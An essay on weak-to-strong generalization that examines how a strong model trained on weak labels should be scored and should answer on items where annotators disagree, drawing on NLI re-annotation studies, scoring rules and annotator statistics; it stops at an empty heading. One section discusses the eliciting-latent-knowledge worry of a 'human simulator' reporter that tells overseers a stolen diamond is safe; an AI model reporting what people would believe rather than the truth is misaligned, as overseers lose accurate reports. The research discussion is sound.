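# What counts as success for a strong model trained on weak labels when the items are ambiguous

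## Weak labels, strong students and the score used to judge them

A capable model trained on labels from a less capable one often ends up more accurate than the model that labelled the data, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to meet later. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Once models do things that their raters cannot check, the ratings will contain mistakes that nobody notices. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of a superhuman system.

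Their experiment scores each model by comparing its answers with an answer key. This is uncontroversial for a question about the boiling point of water. But many test items ask whether a tweet is positive, whether an excuse is reasonable or whether one sentence follows from another, and careful, informed people disagree about some of these. On those items, it is unclear whether the large model should repeat the small model's label, give it with more confidence, or contradict it.

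### The experiment, step by step

Burns and colleagues used base models (models fresh from pretraining, with no tuning to follow instructions) from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For a language task the procedure runs like this:

1. Split the training data in half. Fine-tune a small model on the first half with gold labels, meaning the labels that the dataset's makers count as correct. The result is the weak supervisor.
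2. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and keep its predictions as weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. This model is the strong student, and it never sees a gold label.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels, to get an upper reference point, the strong ceiling.
5. Score all three on a separate test set, against gold labels.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, turns the three scores into one number:

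PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as the ceiling gets 1.

In an image-recognition experiment from the same paper, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that put 56.6% of the test photographs in the right category. The student was a simple classifier on top of a much better vision network that had learned from unlabeled images. The student reached 74.9% when trained on gold labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, which is a PGR of about 41.5%.

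A less capable vision network, used as the student, reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. It was less accurate than the more capable student but had a higher PGR because its ceiling was lower. Comparisons of PGR should therefore include the raw accuracies.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, gets a PGR of 0. That score is reasonable when the supervisor is wrong, but much less obviously so when the supervisor has given one of two defensible answers. Burns and colleagues expected plain training on weak labels to produce this kind of copying if the data were unlimited. With limited data, the students did not copy perfectly, and larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did.

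### The results of 2023

The language tasks came from 22 existing datasets, which Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. They report that GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor (a small member of the GPT-4 family, not GPT-2 itself), typically recovered about half of the gap. But for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR from plain training was about 25%. Adding a training term that rewards confidence raised it to nearly 80%. With better supervisors, the largest students often passed 50% without that term.

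Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling for ChatGPT, where the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

These are results about models that are now several generations old, but the basic effect has held up on others. EleutherAI used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion, and found a positive PGR on 21 datasets. On four more, supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. (Its measure was how reliably a model ranks "yes" items above "no" items, rather than accuracy, so its PGRs are not directly comparable with the ones above.)

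### Gold labels and the people behind them

A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives each class a probability, such as 70% "yes" and 30% "no". On the language tasks the weak labels were soft and the gold labels were hard, so the student was trained on probabilities but scored against single classes. A weak label of 60% is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect either the supervisor's low confidence on an easy question or real disagreement among people about the answer.

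Gold labels usually come from one annotator or from a vote among a few. Natural language inference is a good task for checking how reliable such a vote is. Annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In two of the standard datasets, five annotators labelled each test item and the majority label became the gold label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 of these items on which only three of the five had agreed.

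Their instructions to annotators include a good example of a clear item, one on which careful people would nearly all agree. The premise is that a guitarist is playing in a band, and it follows that some people are performing, which is the hypothesis.

One contested item pairs a premise describing a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached with the hypothesis that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Its gold label is entailment because three of the original five annotators chose it. Of the 100 new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Someone who pictures a skydiver after a jump will choose entailment, while someone who pictures a paraglider out for pleasure will choose neutral because the premise doesn't mention safety. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the split, because Nie and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test on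 easy items, kept checking them with more easy items, and blocked those who did badly.

### Three reasons for a mismatch

When a weak label differs from the gold label, the supervisor has often made a mistake. For example, it might label "nobody is performing" as true when a guitarist is playing in a band. Weak-to-strong experiments are about cases like this, where the weak label is wrong and a good student should overrule it.

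Sometimes the gold label is wrong. Another item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label is entailment, again by three votes to two. But she might be listening to a podcast or nothing, and 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. A supervisor that labels this item neutral is right but loses the point, as does a student that learns that label from it.

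The item may instead be contested, in which case neither label is wrong. If the gold label for the parachute item is entailment and the supervisor labels it neutral, each label matches the judgment of half the population.

When Nie and colleagues collected more labels, the majority label changed on 25% of the re-labelled items from one dataset and 32% from the other, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. These figures don't give a count of mistakes in the gold labels, because they also include near-ties. In a related set of short stories, one item's gold label lost its majority by 52 votes to 48, a margin too small to treat the change as a correction.

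A better way to separate mistakes from real disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation error, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people chose different labels for valid reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it later judged their own explanation valid.

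One of their items shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a legitimate reading. The premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. In the first round, the annotators used all three labels. In the second, all four rejected the explanation for entailment, so that label was clearly an error. The annotator who had proposed contradiction also rejected it on rereading, but two of the other three found it reasonable. The paper's rule therefore treats contradiction as an error, although a majority vote of the other annotators would have accepted it.

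Even after the annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so removing errors did not eliminate the disagreement. This average can't be used to estimate how common contested items are, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their sample from items already known for disagreement.

Some of what remains may come from the annotators rather than the items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds of labels in *VariErr NLI* to estimate each item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators. These differences matter for weak-to-strong training because a model can learn them. If one group of annotators regularly labels items like the parachute one as entailment, a model trained on that group's labels can learn this labelling convention along with the task.

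### Who is wrong?

Burns and colleagues list the ability to disagree with the supervisor "when the weak supervision is wrong" among the properties of a good student. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), expresses a similar hope that the student will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" even where the labels are flawed. Both formulations require a fact about who is wrong, which exists for the guitarist item but not for the parachute item, or at least the gold label does not supply it.

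The measurements rest on the same presupposition. To find out whether students copy mistakes, Burns and colleagues measured agreement between student and supervisor separately on items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong, and took lower agreement on the wrong ones as a good sign. But a contested item falls into one group or the other depending on how a handful of annotators happened to vote. The strong ceiling has a similar difficulty. It is meant to capture everything the strong model knows about the task, but the thing to know about the parachute item is that people split evenly on it, and a hard gold label cannot represent that.

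Researchers who study calibration (whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time) face the same problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites Baan and colleagues' argument that the standard calibration error has no clear meaning on items that really divide annotators, since it checks the model against a single right answer and these items don't have one. Accuracy also needs a single right answer, and PGR is normally calculated from three accuracies.

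Burns and colleagues do say that they are setting questions of value aside. They assume that nobody needs to settle hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. That may be true, but it is an assumption about the larger plan, and it doesn't help decide how to mark an item on which the annotators disagree.

### Where contested items could enter the tasks

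Ambiguity is hardly a concern for some of the tasks, because chess puzzles have a best move and most school science questions have a right answer. It is more of a concern for four other kinds of task.

Four of the 22 language datasets are moral judgement sets from the ETHICS collection. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the collection, discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed. This removes disagreement within one pool of annotators, who came from the United States, Canada and Britain, but not disagreement between that pool and others. Some evidence suggests that the gap between pools is small. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels on the commonsense part of ETHICS, though that part is not among the four datasets. EleutherAI's models also all scored almost perfectly on four datasets, three of which were from ETHICS, and a small model could hardly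 do that if many of the gold labels were close to random.

*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories as the English sets, reports agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for some questions about duties and fairness, but only 0.18 for the utilitarian category, which concerns human well-being. If the English sets contain unreliable labels, they are most likely in the utilitarian category.

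The ambiguity looks worse for sentiment, and one of the 22 datasets consists of tweets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a re-labelling of part of Sentiment140, a tweet collection. Four or five people rated each text, and they disagreed about 40% of the time. A model that also received the annotator's age and background predicted the ratings much better than one that pooled all annotators, so a good part of the disagreement is systematic. However, these ratings used a five-point scale, which leaves more room to differ than yes or no, and the tweets may not be the ones that Burns and colleagues used.

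The inference task comes from the second round of the dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses designed to fool a model, and other workers checked the labels. In that round the checkers agreed with the writer 84.6% of the time, and an item could enter the test set even if one checker disagreed. To get a yes-or-no question, Burns and colleagues merged "neutral" with "contradiction", so the model only has to decide whether the hypothesis definitely follows.

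The merger removes disputes between contradiction and neutral. For example, one item has a premise that contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons, and a hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both. Two checkers called this a contradiction and one called it neutral, but the merger makes their three answers the same. Disputes between entailment and neutral remain, including the one over the parachute item.

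In the final task, reward modelling, each item is a conversation with two possible replies. The gold label records which reply a labeller preferred, so it is itself an opinion. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why students did so much worse on this task than on the language tasks. Disagreement among labellers is one possible explanation, but the dataset is proprietary, and the published results don't separate the comparisons on which labellers would agree from those on which they wouldn't.

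## Choosing what the student should output on a contested item

Suppose 60% of careful annotators would label an item "yes" and the other 40% would label it "no". These shares are the item's label distribution. With only two labels, one number describes it: p, the share who would say "yes", is 0.6. Suppose also that the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%. The strong student could then do one of five things:

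- **Reproduce** the weak label, by also giving "yes" 70%.
- **Sharpen** it, by keeping to "yes" with more confidence, say 99%.
- **Override** it, by answering "no".
- **Report the label distribution**, by giving "yes" 60%, the share of people who would choose it.
- **Abstain**, by giving no answer and flagging the item for a person to look at.

Reproducing and reporting give similar numbers here, but only because the supervisor's confidence happens to be close to the human split. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski checked whether a model's probabilities normally resemble such a split in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by current standards, on five inference datasets and compared its probabilities with about 40 human judgments per item. Even on items where the model's top label matched the majority's, the only ones they kept, the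 fit was poor. Their measure of mismatch was 0.37, against 0.03 for labels drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. The model's confidence depended mostly on the dataset. On one it nearly always spread its probability over several labels, and on another it typically put almost all of it on one label, whether or not people agreed about the item.

A student that reproduces a weak label of 70% may therefore be far from the share of people who would say "yes".

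### What each score rewards

Whoever picks a score has already picked among these targets, perhaps without meaning to.

Take accuracy first, and suppose that the gold label comes from one annotator chosen at random. (Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels*, model hard labels in this way, as single draws from an item's true soft label.) A student that always answers "yes" is right 60% of the time. A student that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time agrees with the annotator on "yes" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and on "no" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so it is right only 52% of the time. In general, a student that says "yes" with probability q has an expected accuracy of

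qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is a straight line in q, so the best value is always at one end, and the student does best by always giving the majority answer. If the gold label is a majority vote among five annotators, it is "yes" about 68% of the time, and the advantage of always saying "yes" grows.

Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Normally any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", so students that give 60%, 70% and 99% all get the same score. Only the student that overrides does worse, at 40%. If the supervisor had favoured "no", overriding would have been the best choice. Accuracy therefore rewards agreeing with the majority, whichever side the supervisor is on, and doesn't distinguish between reproducing, reporting and sharpening when all three give the majority's answer.

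Log loss does distinguish them. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that turned up, so lower is better. A student that reports 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.67, and one that reproduces the supervisor's 0.7 does only slightly worse, at 0.70. But sharpening to 0.99 raises the expected loss to 1.85, because two times in five the label is "no" and the loss is about 4.6. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability, which here is 0.6.

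The true probability here is the probability under whatever process supplies the labels. If the student is scored against the weak supervisor's soft labels, its best answer is 0.7. A student in plain weak-to-strong training is in roughly this position, because its training loss favours reproducing the supervisor's labels while its test accuracy favours agreeing with the majority of annotators.

Neither score allows for abstaining. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong, so a guess is always at least as good. To make abstention worthwhile, someone has to give it a smaller penalty than a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for flagging an item instead of answering, the student should flag every item it has more than a 30% chance of getting wrong. It would flag the item with a 60/40 split and answer one with an 80/20 split. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier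 Evaluation* (2026) instead reduces the penalty for errors on items where annotators disagree. The student still has to answer, but the penalty for giving the minority answer is small.

These choices can change which model looks best. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, had people and models answer five yes-or-no questions about 300 TikTok posts connected with a German state election. Annotators largely agreed on two of the questions, such as whether a post was political, and the study scored models on those against the majority answer. On the other three, it scored them against the share of annotators who said "yes", so if three out of five said "yes", the target was 60%.

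Results from one small dataset suggest that a stronger student won't automatically be better at reporting how people's answers split. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL did worse than the smaller and larger versions on questions where people agreed, but it came closest of the three to the human split on whether a post was intolerant. The 72-billion-parameter version came closest on the other two disputed questions. In the other model family, the middle-sized version matched or beat the largest in five of six comparisons with the human split.

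None of this shows which target is right, because it all depends on a score that someone chose. The choice of target has to be based on why the item is contested and how the output will be used.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

The older view is that every item has one true label, which nobody observes directly. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed the classic method for finding it. The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, uses the guess to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, and uses those error rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing. Reliable annotators end up with more influence than careless ones. On this view, disagreement is a nuisance, and a student should move towards the one true label, by sharpening or overriding as needed.

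For researchers who study human label variation, and for a related group called the perspectivists, the natural target is the label distribution. Aroyo and Welty's "Crowd Truth" framework treats a label as a distribution over interpretations, according to *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026). Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold. The perspectivists collect many labels per item to sample the range of judgments in a population. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, credit the idea to Cabitza and colleagues.

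The best evidence against always using a single label is that splits among annotators can be reproduced with new annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to rate 496 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If disagreement were only noise around a true value, one bell curve should describe the ratings for each pair. So they fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, and tested which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture contained a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally improved predictions of the held-back ratings. Most of the other pairs had a consensus, so the experiment also supports using a single label most of the time.

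However, a stable split does not show that both sides are right, because two groups with different knowledge would also produce one. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers reason in a circle, taking disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then using that subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Plank herself lists separating errors from signal as an open challenge. Researchers don't even agree on which causes of disagreement count as error and which as signal. A taxonomy that *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* summarises classes ambiguity, missing information and sloppy work as sources of noise, and counts only subjectivity as a source of genuine disagreement.

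*From Ground Truth to Measurement* writes both views into a single statistical model. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

- μ_j, the meaning of the item that the whole population shares,
- δ_ij, the stable way in which this annotator reads this item differently,
- β_j, how hard or ambiguous the item is for everyone,
- ρ_i, the annotator's habits across items, such as missing subtle cues, and
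- σ_ijt, passing influences such as tiredness.

The δ term represents interpretive variation, and the last three terms represent measurement error, which affects how reliably people express what they believe. If δ is zero, each item has one true label, as Dawid and Skene assumed, whereas a large δ means the true label depends on the annotator. Tiredness adds noise in both cases, so even someone who wants the student to report the label distribution should want slips removed from it first.

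The paper fits versions of this model to the inference items of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose annotators later judged their own explanations. It counts an item as ambiguous if the annotators accepted more than one label for it. The odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items when an error was defined as departing from the consensus, but about a third lower when it was defined as rejecting one's own earlier explanation. Annotators mostly stood by their labels where they differed from others, although this partly follows from how the paper defines ambiguity.

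The paper concludes that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single one, but a mixture of shared difficulty and individual reading, which the paper allows for, seems the safer description. By the paper's own criterion, individual truths should produce large variance between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, compared with the variance between items. The variance was 0.94 between items, 0.02 between labellers and 0.23 between pairs. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, some of whom accepted explanations more readily than others. With four annotators, none of the figures about people can be very precise.

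### The worry about simulating people

Alignment researchers have a different reason to distrust human labels as a target. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its owners train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", but they can train it only on scenes that people understand.

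Two different reporters would do equally well on those scenes. The direct translator puts the prediction model's inferences into human terms, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Training may even favour the simulator, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes and so gets a lower loss.

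Burns and colleagues designed their experiments partly with this failure in mind, but they warn that the experiments may make it look too easy to avoid, because their students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a particular small model. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which would make people easy to imitate.

This worry applies to reporting the label distribution as well as to reproducing the weak label. A model that correctly predicts that 95% of viewers would believe the diamond is safe is still simulating people rather than reporting where the diamond is.

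But the argument explicitly requires honest answers only to unambiguous questions. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it doesn't have to answer "Is that really a strawberry?" correctly, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. Under this argument, it is better to ask how the object came about, which is more likely to have a clear answer.

They also suggest a way to keep arbitrary human choices from favouring the simulator. Each answer the reporter gives is compared with a generated alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if a human judge finds it unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. On the evenly split parachute item, both labels would get a loss of 0. This removes the pressure to copy one pool's convention, but it doesn't specify what the student should output.

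The views conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different items. Four causes of disagreement make this clearer.

### Missing context

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses "Oh, that's just perfect", which can be sincere or sarcastic, as an example of an item that annotators cannot label consistently even by their own standards. Two imagined annotators are asked whether the remark is offensive. Each gives one answer on one occasion and the opposite on another, and on reflection stands by neither.

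The speaker presumably knew what they meant, so Dawid and Skene's assumption that each item has one true label is reasonable here. But their method can't find that label, because all the annotators lack the same fact, and adding votes or weighting them by reliability won't supply it. The student should abstain and ask what happened just before the remark.

Sometimes the student has to act without an answer, and then it should give a probability, which should not always match the annotators' split. If 70% of annotators guess that a remark is sarcastic, it doesn't follow that 70% of such remarks are. A strong student that has read far more conversation than the supervisor might have good grounds for saying 90%. The label distribution is the right target when the student is predicting how readers will take the remark, but to predict what the speaker meant, the student should use its own estimate,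 even if that overrides the weak label.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they were given more context. They showed people either two words, the sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph and a sentence, and asked whether one followed from the other. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one case, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking until they read about boating on a particular canal. Then one group decided that the boating ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

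The experiment was exploratory, and some of the increase could be because longer texts are more tiring to read. The added text was whatever surrounded the sentence on Wikipedia, which may not include the fact the label depends on. A useful flag would therefore identify the missing fact, such as whether the speaker was thanking someone, instead of just marking the item as needing more text.

### Vague instructions

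Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found two distinct groups of answers to an item that depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. They told people to use their best judgment about how likely the second sentence was to be true, but did not specify a standard. In formal logic, a sentence follows only if it is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true, so the possibility of one gentle swat is enough for a "no". Under the usual working definition in language research, a sentence follows if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true, which makes "yes" more reasonable.

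If the people running the project know which standard they want, they should write it down and have the item relabelled. The item may then become clear, and any weak label that follows the other standard will be a mistake that the student should override. Until someone chooses a standard, the student can't follow the supervisor's intent about gentle swats, because nobody has formed one. Dawid and Skene's method would still return a single answer, but that answer would only estimate what the annotators tended to assume.

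Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would rather not tighten the instructions, because they want models to learn the inferences people make in ordinary life, and strict rules would make the task less natural. For that purpose, the student should learn and report the split in people's judgments.

The case for reproducing the labellers' convention is also strongest here. If an insurer's claims staff have always read "forceful" narrowly, a student that will work alongside them should read it narrowly too, and a survey of the general public would be of little use. The convention is in effect an unwritten instruction. But this holds only if someone at the company would endorse the convention when asked. If it merely reflects who was labelling that month, consistency with it is worth much less.

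Better instructions also have limits. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a scale from observable facts to judgments that draw on people's backgrounds and beliefs, and uses a task's place on that scale to decide whether to resolve disagreement or preserve it. It argues that for the most subjective tasks, no labelling scheme can fully define the concept without making the task artificial.

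### Differing values

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* illustrates purely interpretive variation with two annotators who read "You're being ridiculous" and have all the context they need. One finds it offensive and the other doesn't, and each would give the same answer next week. They disagree because they have different thresholds for offence.

Suppose the supervisor labels a remark offensive and the student leans toward labeling it inoffensive. The main objection to overriding the supervisor's label is that the supervisor hasn't missed anything. Correcting a factual error gives the supervisor something it would want, but here the student would only replace the supervisor's view with its own, or with the view its training happened to produce. Overriding the label could still raise the student's accuracy if the gold label came from more lenient annotators, and the gain would then look like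 successful weak-to-strong generalization.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the objection. Its method trains a model without human labels, using concepts the model already has. To find the method's limits, the researchers imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, told only to judge which poem was better, did no better than guessing. When labels are the only source of information about what somebody likes, a model gains nothing from being more capable than its supervisor.

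The researchers designed this test to be impossible, though, and people's ideas about what is offensive are far easier to predict than a private love of the sun. A strong student may know well how different groups would react to the remark, so it could report the distribution of their reactions accurately. That knowledge doesn't give it the authority to choose a side.

A good reply to the objection is that reproducing the weak label isn't neutral either. The supervisor got its threshold from one pool of annotators. If the student copies it and then judges millions of comments, that pool's convention becomes the rule for people who had no part in setting it. But that doesn't make overriding the label any better, since the student's threshold also came from somewhere and is probably harder to trace. The reply does support reporting the distribution and saying whose it is, because a figure of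 60% for one country's crowdworkers may not hold for anyone else.

Sharpening is a bad choice here even when it follows the majority, because it hides the 40% who disagree, and everything that uses the student's output will treat the matter as settled. Dawid and Skene's model has a similar problem because it has to count one of the two annotators as mistaken.

Knowing that 60% of people find a comment offensive doesn't determine whether a platform should leave it up or take it down. That depends on how bad it is to remove harmless comments compared with leaving up hurtful ones. Whoever is responsible for the platform should choose the cutoff for removal, and the student can then apply it. If that person has already chosen and the weak labels reflect the choice, it is appropriate for the student to reproduce them.

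### Hard questions that have an answer

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives a hypothetical example in which two annotators repeatedly label the true statement "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures." The annotator with medical knowledge labels it true every time, and the one without it labels it false every time. By a strict definition, this item is not contested, because careful and informed people would agree about it. It only looks contested when many of the annotators are uninformed.

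The student should give the true answer if it can identify it. This means being more confident than a weak label that is right but hesitant, and overriding one that is wrong. The label distribution is a bad target for someone who wants the fact, because it measures how many annotators know it. Even a proper scoring rule can penalise a model heavily for giving the right answer if it scores the model against those labels. If 60% of lay annotators label a true statement "false", a student that gives "true" a probability of 99% has an expected log loss of 2.77 against their labels, while one that reports the 60/40 split gets 0.67. Scored against the fact, the confident student's loss is 0.01.

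The worry about human simulators is strongest here, and the argument from human label variation is weakest. Dawid and Skene have the right goal, finding the one true label, but their method needs enough informed annotators. If nine out of ten annotators share a false belief, the method will probably rate the tenth as unreliable.

Overriding is still only as good as the student's knowledge, and recent evidence suggests that this knowledge is hard to elicit when a dataset also contains questions without clear answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that tests of unsupervised elicitation methods often use only items to which the model can give a well-defined answer. They built datasets that also include items without such answers, and others in which some feature was more prominent than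 truth or the classes were unbalanced. No technique performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining techniques helped only partly. The methods tested use no labels or labels only on easy items, so the result doesn't carry over directly to weak supervision. But it is a reason to be careful with any training that encourages a student to trust itself on every item in a mixed dataset.

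A more basic difficulty is that the vitamin D claim and "You're being ridiculous" can produce the same pattern of votes, with annotators split into stable, consistent groups. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* acknowledges that its statistics cannot distinguish these cases, because structured disagreement may come from unequal expertise instead of different but equally valid views. Yet if the goal is the right answer, the student should override a wrong label about vitamin D but not a label about offence. Choosing the target therefore requires some evidence beyond the votes about why people voted as they did, such as their reasons or their expertise. Getting that evidence is also the hard part of finding the contested items in a test set.

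### From cause and use to a target

The right output depends on the intended use as much as on the cause of the disagreement. A public health agency that wants to know how many people misunderstand vitamin D needs the label distribution, errors included, while a patient needs the correct answer. Sharpening the distribution is justified only when a correct answer exists and the student has good evidence for it. When nobody can tell why the annotators disagree, flagging the item is the safest default if someone has time to review it.

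| Why annotators disagree | What the output is for | What the student should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Someone can supply the missing fact | Abstain, and name the fact |
| Missing context | Predicting how readers will take it | Report the label distribution |
| Missing context | Acting on what was meant, with no chance to ask | Give its own probability for each reading |
| Vague instructions | Applying a standard that someone can still clarify | Abstain until the instructions are clear, then follow them |
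| Vague instructions | Matching an organisation's established practice | Reproduce the convention, if the organisation endorses it |
| Vague instructions | Modelling how people ordinarily read | Report the label distribution |
| Differing values | Informing a later decision | Report the label distribution and name the population |
| Differing values | Making one decision that applies to everyone | Apply the cutoff set by whoever is responsible; abstain if there is none |
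| Hard question with an answer | Getting the answer right | Sharpen a correct weak label and override a wrong one; abstain if unsure |
| Hard question with an answer | Measuring what people believe | Report the label distribution |
| Unknown | Any use that allows for review | Abstain and flag the item |

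## Finding the contested items in a test set

Choosing a target for contested items is of little use until someone has identified them. These items can account for much of a model's measured error. Nie and colleagues found that language models from 2020 were about 90% accurate on the items with the most human agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least.

The contested items should all be marked before anyone scores a student model. Otherwise it is too easy to decide that the items the model got wrong were the contested ones.

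It should also use the same labels the student will choose between. On one of Nie and colleagues' items, 100 annotators split 56 to 44 between contradiction and neutral, but all 100 would count as "no" under the yes-or-no labels of Burns and colleagues' inference task.

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labels for each item from several people in a stated population.
2. Ask each person for a one-sentence reason.
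3. Go back to the same people a month or more later and have them judge the reasons, including their own.
4. Have experts adjudicate a sample, including some items on which everyone agreed.

### How many labels are enough?

Annotators disagree somewhat even on clear items, because people make mistakes. Nie and colleagues tested their annotators on items where more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and the average annotator's accuracy levelled off at about 92%. An item that nobody would seriously dispute can therefore behave as if p were about 0.9.

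If n people label an item independently, the probability that exactly k of them say "no" is

C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With five annotators and p = 0.9, all five say "yes" 59% of the time, one dissents 33% of the time, and two or more dissent 8% of the time. With p = 0.5, all five still agree 6% of the time.

These error rates matter because most items in a typical test set are clear. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items have p = 0.9 and the other 100 have p = 0.5. A rule that flags any item with a 3–2 vote will catch about 63 of the evenly split items, but it will also flag about 73 of the clear ones, so more than half of the flagged items will be clear. Flagging every item with at least one dissenting vote will catch about 94 of the evenly split items but also about 369 clear ones, so no cut-off works well with five votes.

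More annotators help, though slowly. In this table, an item is flagged when more than 20% of its labels are in the minority.

| Annotators per item | Minority votes needed to flag | 90/10 items flagged | 70/30 items missed | 50/50 items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 56% | 38% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 38% | 11% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 24% | 1% |
| 50 | 11 | 1% | 8% | under 0.1% |

Twenty annotators are enough to find items with even splits, but they miss about a quarter of items with 70/30 splits. No number of annotators can reliably classify an item whose true split is exactly at the cut-off. Using two cut-offs is safer, for example calling an item clear if the minority is below 15% and contested if it is above 25%, and reporting the items in between separately.

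Experiments with real labels give similar numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew small samples from Nie and colleagues' 100 labels per item and calculated each item's entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the labels are evenly spread. Entropy from three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with entropy from all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.85 for twenty. The original five annotators had split 3–2 on all of these items, so the correlations would probably be higher in a set that also had many clear items.

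Kohli also trained models on the smaller samples. Ten labels per item gave 91% of the possible improvement in matching the label distribution, but only 74% of the improvement in ranking items by how much people disagree about them. Finding contested items is mostly a ranking problem, and ranking needed 20 to 50 labels per item.

Two labels per item are enough to estimate the average disagreement in a test set, because two random annotators disagree about an item with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who would label it positive. However, an average disagreement of 18% could mean that every item has a 90/10 split, or that 36% of the items have a 50/50 split and everyone agrees on the rest.

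### What happens when more people label the same items

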